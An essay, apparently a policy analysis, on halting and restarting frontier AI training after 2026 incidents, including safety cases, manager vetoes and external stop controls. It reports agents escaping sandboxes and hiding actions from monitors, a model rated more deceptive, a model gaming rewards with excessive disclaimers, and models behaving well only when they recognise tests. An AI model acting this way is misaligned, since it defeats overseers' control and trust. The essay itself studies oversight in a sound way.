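Astra's good result is also weak evidence about the model the restarted run would produce. The run was for future versions of Astra, and further training can make a model worse, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to push ahead without asking. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date.

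A company that restarts training an AI model after a halt has to keep testing it because, unlike a repaired gate switch in a factory, the model keeps changing after it is tested.

**The October restart.** After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and found no remaining route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that take more effort may remain.

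OpenAI also stopped giving models in training any access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use instead. Cutting off access is the strongest measure in any of the restarts because it removes part of the hazard by design and relies less on someone noticing an escape. It matters especially during training because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, a model may not have completed its safety training.

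The company says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. It should decide this now, before a team that needs the internet for a late project asks for an exception.

Outsiders had no chance to object before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, because it didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published flaws they had found during their pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. At a chemical plant, staff would ask a second person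 to check the work before closing the permit.

### Going back to before the fault

Anthropic lifted its training halt in stages. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments (sets of tasks with their software and grading) stayed off until someone had reviewed them by hand, and others stayed off pending a better monitor. This is close to the machine rule, since ending the halt for one environment doesn't restart the others.

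Outside firms could resume cybersecurity tests after Anthropic had asked them to commit to new practices. Before a series of tests, for example, the firms should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task is solvable.

For a model, removing the danger can mean undoing part of its training. In February, staff at Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had taught it to do this, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. Filtering the model's output would not have removed the behaviour.

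OpenAI may be doing something similar with GPT-6.1 Astra. It hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. This will help only if the faults came from the later training, since faults from the base model may return.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could obtain by cheating, and required a new certification before a repaired environment could be used in another training run. The company concedes that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. People deciding whether to lift a halt can make the same mistake if they expect nuisance stops.

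Even a careful review may miss a serious fault. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no indication of misbehaviour as severe as that in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a task with no permitted solution. A clean result supports lifting a halt, but the company still needs containment that works if the tests missed a fault.

### When competitors carry on

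A company can also remove a halt in advance by dropping the rule that would have triggered it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies from AI developers set conditions for halting development if the developer's protections fell short. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

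There is a serious argument for such a rule. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most powerful model, and the world may be no safer. A pause then reduces total risk only if:

own added risk > extra risk from competitors because of the pause

Suppose continuing to train with weak safeguards adds a 2% chance of a disaster, while pausing would let a careless competitor take the lead and add a 0.5% chance. Pausing is still much safer. Continuing would be safer only if the competitor would add more than 2%.

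A company can use this argument honestly only if it knows how its competitors would respond and how good their safeguards are. OpenAI says it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Without this knowledge, a company can easily assume the worst about its competitors, which lets it justify continuing.

If several closely matched companies all adopted Anthropic's exception, none would pause, because none would have a significant lead. Each could cite the others as its reason for continuing, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

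A competitor's conduct should not count in an assessment of whether a training run is safe, because it doesn't affect whether the sandbox contains the system. Similarly, a factory owner couldn't defend taping a gate switch by saying that the factory across the road does the same, or that he might lose orders while his machine is off.

Competition can still matter when the company decides, separately from the safety assessment, whether to accept a risk that the assessment found too high. Accepting it might sometimes be right. But the company should then state openly that the run isn't safe enough and that it wants to proceed because of a competitor. If it counts competition as a factor in the safety assessment, readers will think the engineers found the run safe.

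The comparison with factories favours the companies in one respect. Machine safety law applies to every manufacturer that sells in the same market, so a careful manufacturer is at little disadvantage against a careless one. AI developers have less of this protection. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and a competitor that skips monitoring doesn't need that extra computing power.

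Anthropic and OpenAI both want common rules. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible. OpenAI says confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace. According to thezvi, the two companies and Google plan a joint standards body by early 2027.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits that no company could exceed without showing it had adequate safeguards. This would amount to a halt by default at each limit. They suggested basing the limits on other tests as well as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal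 also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

There are no common rules yet, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that a company has to keep going because others do. OpenAI halted its work three times between July and September and accepted the competitive disadvantage. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, for reasons it described as unrelated to any safety incident. A competitor's halt can also be a reason to wait. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic could hold back its own next large models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up.

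Anthropic's partial halts in the summer also show that a company may stop without a general commitment to do so. In mid-August, it still said its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is consistent with the halts, which applied to particular environments and tests rather than whole models.

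Without a rule, a halt depends on what managers think at the time. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a critical capability during development as well as before release. When Astra showed signs of reaching the critical level, the staff who wanted to slow down could point to this rule, which the company had adopted 16 months earlier.

### A safety case before each run

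On 28 September, while its most capable models were still halted, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

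When OpenAI's monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so a run does not proceed until somebody has shown that it may.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring, so a case for one training run might make the claims in the table below. The evidence comes from the guidelines, and the last column gives examples of findings that should defeat each claim.

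| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating or escape attempts | Agents and people have checked the training data, and graders penalise attacks on the test environment | The model earns high rewards for a task it didn't solve |
| A model that tries to get out will fail | Versions of the model from the same run have attacked the sandbox and every service it can touch | A way out that nobody has closed |
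| If it gets out, someone will stop it before it does harm | Live monitoring, records that nobody can alter, and an alert that can pause the run | An alert that reaches staff too late |

The claims support each other only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognises a test may behave well during the checks and worse afterwards, which would undermine the evidence for the first claim and possibly the second. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which training may not continue.

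The third claim depends on time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so an hour may pass before anyone stops the run. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops further output from a research run within 35 seconds of an order. This speeds up the last step, but most of the hour comes before the order. Under a further guideline, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a top-priority alert in time.

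OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. OpenAI describes the problem fairly, but a company with a weak safety case should keep its runs small rather than use this difficulty to excuse a large one.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the long-task model, which misbehaved while staff were using it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly closed this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

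### Who could reject the case

OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

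Giving each manager a veto is better than letting a majority decide. If three managers each independently miss a serious flaw half the time, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if they all rely on the same summary from the training team, they will all miss any flaw the summary leaves out.

They also have the same employer, whose revenue depends on new models. OpenAI's November policy adds an internal advisory group, which may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may oversee them. The committee is further from the training team but still inside the organisation. Neither policy gives a veto to an outside body like the American nuclear regulator.

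It is too early to tell whether the managers will use their vetoes. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the guidelines. The Tribune's account of the preparations mentions security tests, repairs and better monitoring and shutdown systems, but no safety case. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A published list of rejected or delayed runs would be better evidence than the policy, because the review may be a formality if managers have never rejected a run.

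### Who holds the stop

The power to stop an AI system and the power to restart it can belong to the same person or to different people. In a factory, anyone may press the emergency stop. When several people service a machine in the United States, each normally puts a personal lock on its power switch, and the machine stays off until they have all removed their locks.

The developer can usually stop a model that runs on its own computers faster than anyone else, because it can see all the customers' sessions and simultaneously cut off every copy it runs. But it loses money while the model is off, so it has a motive to restart too soon. A customer who depends on the model may instead worry that the developer will switch it off by mistake or during a contract dispute.

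Customers know their own work best and can tell, for example, whether stopping an agent now would leave half the records in neither database. For Astra, OpenAI divides the reset between developer and customer. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action before continuing. In software that customers connect directly to the model, the task stops. The review is useful if the user reads the prompt, but people who approve ordinary prompts out of habit may release a stopped agent the same way. After a serious alert, it would be safer for someone else in the customer's company to approve the restart.

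A customer can't stop copies of a model that other people are using, and a developer can't recall a model that customers have downloaded and run on their own machines. A company that publishes a model for download permanently loses the ability to stop it, so it should settle the safety questions before publishing.

A government has no product to launch and can bind all developers equally, but it isn't neutral. OpenAI notes that governments have a growing interest in the most powerful systems because of national security and competitiveness. A government that wants to use such a system might be slow to halt it, or might halt a company for political reasons. It would also need staff who understand the systems they are halting.

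The laws described so far mostly leave the stop control with the company. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives it to the people who oversee the system for its operator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the AI Act and a Californian law on advanced models, describes the company's own processes for assessing and reducing risk. California's rule for driverless cars goes further by letting emergency services order a fleet out of an area, but the operator still sends the command to the cars.

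Some people would therefore want a stop that the operator can't override. The best argument for it is that operators have overridden or ignored nearly every other kind, from the valve interlock at Formosa to the June alert at OpenAI. A stop controlled by someone outside the company would still work when everyone inside wants to continue.

Such a stop could also do great harm. If a hospital's systems depend on a model, a false alarm could shut them all down at once, and nobody on site could reverse it. An attacker who gained control of the stop could do this on purpose. A remote stop for a widely used model would need at least as much protection against accidental triggering as a crewed rocket's abort system, and a way to bring each customer's work to a safe state.

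These objections are much weaker for training. Nobody's treatment depends on a model still in development, and a wrongly halted run can usually resume from a saved version, so the loss is mostly time and money. An outside body could therefore hold one of the locks on a large training run, alongside the company's head of safety, while customers keep some control over the systems they rely on.

The outsider would have to give reasons for refusing and answer by a fixed deadline, or one person could block a company indefinitely. If the outsider misses the deadline, the run should stay off and someone more senior should decide. The keyholder also has to look at the evidence before handing over the key, which the control room operator at Formosa's Delaware City plant failed to do.
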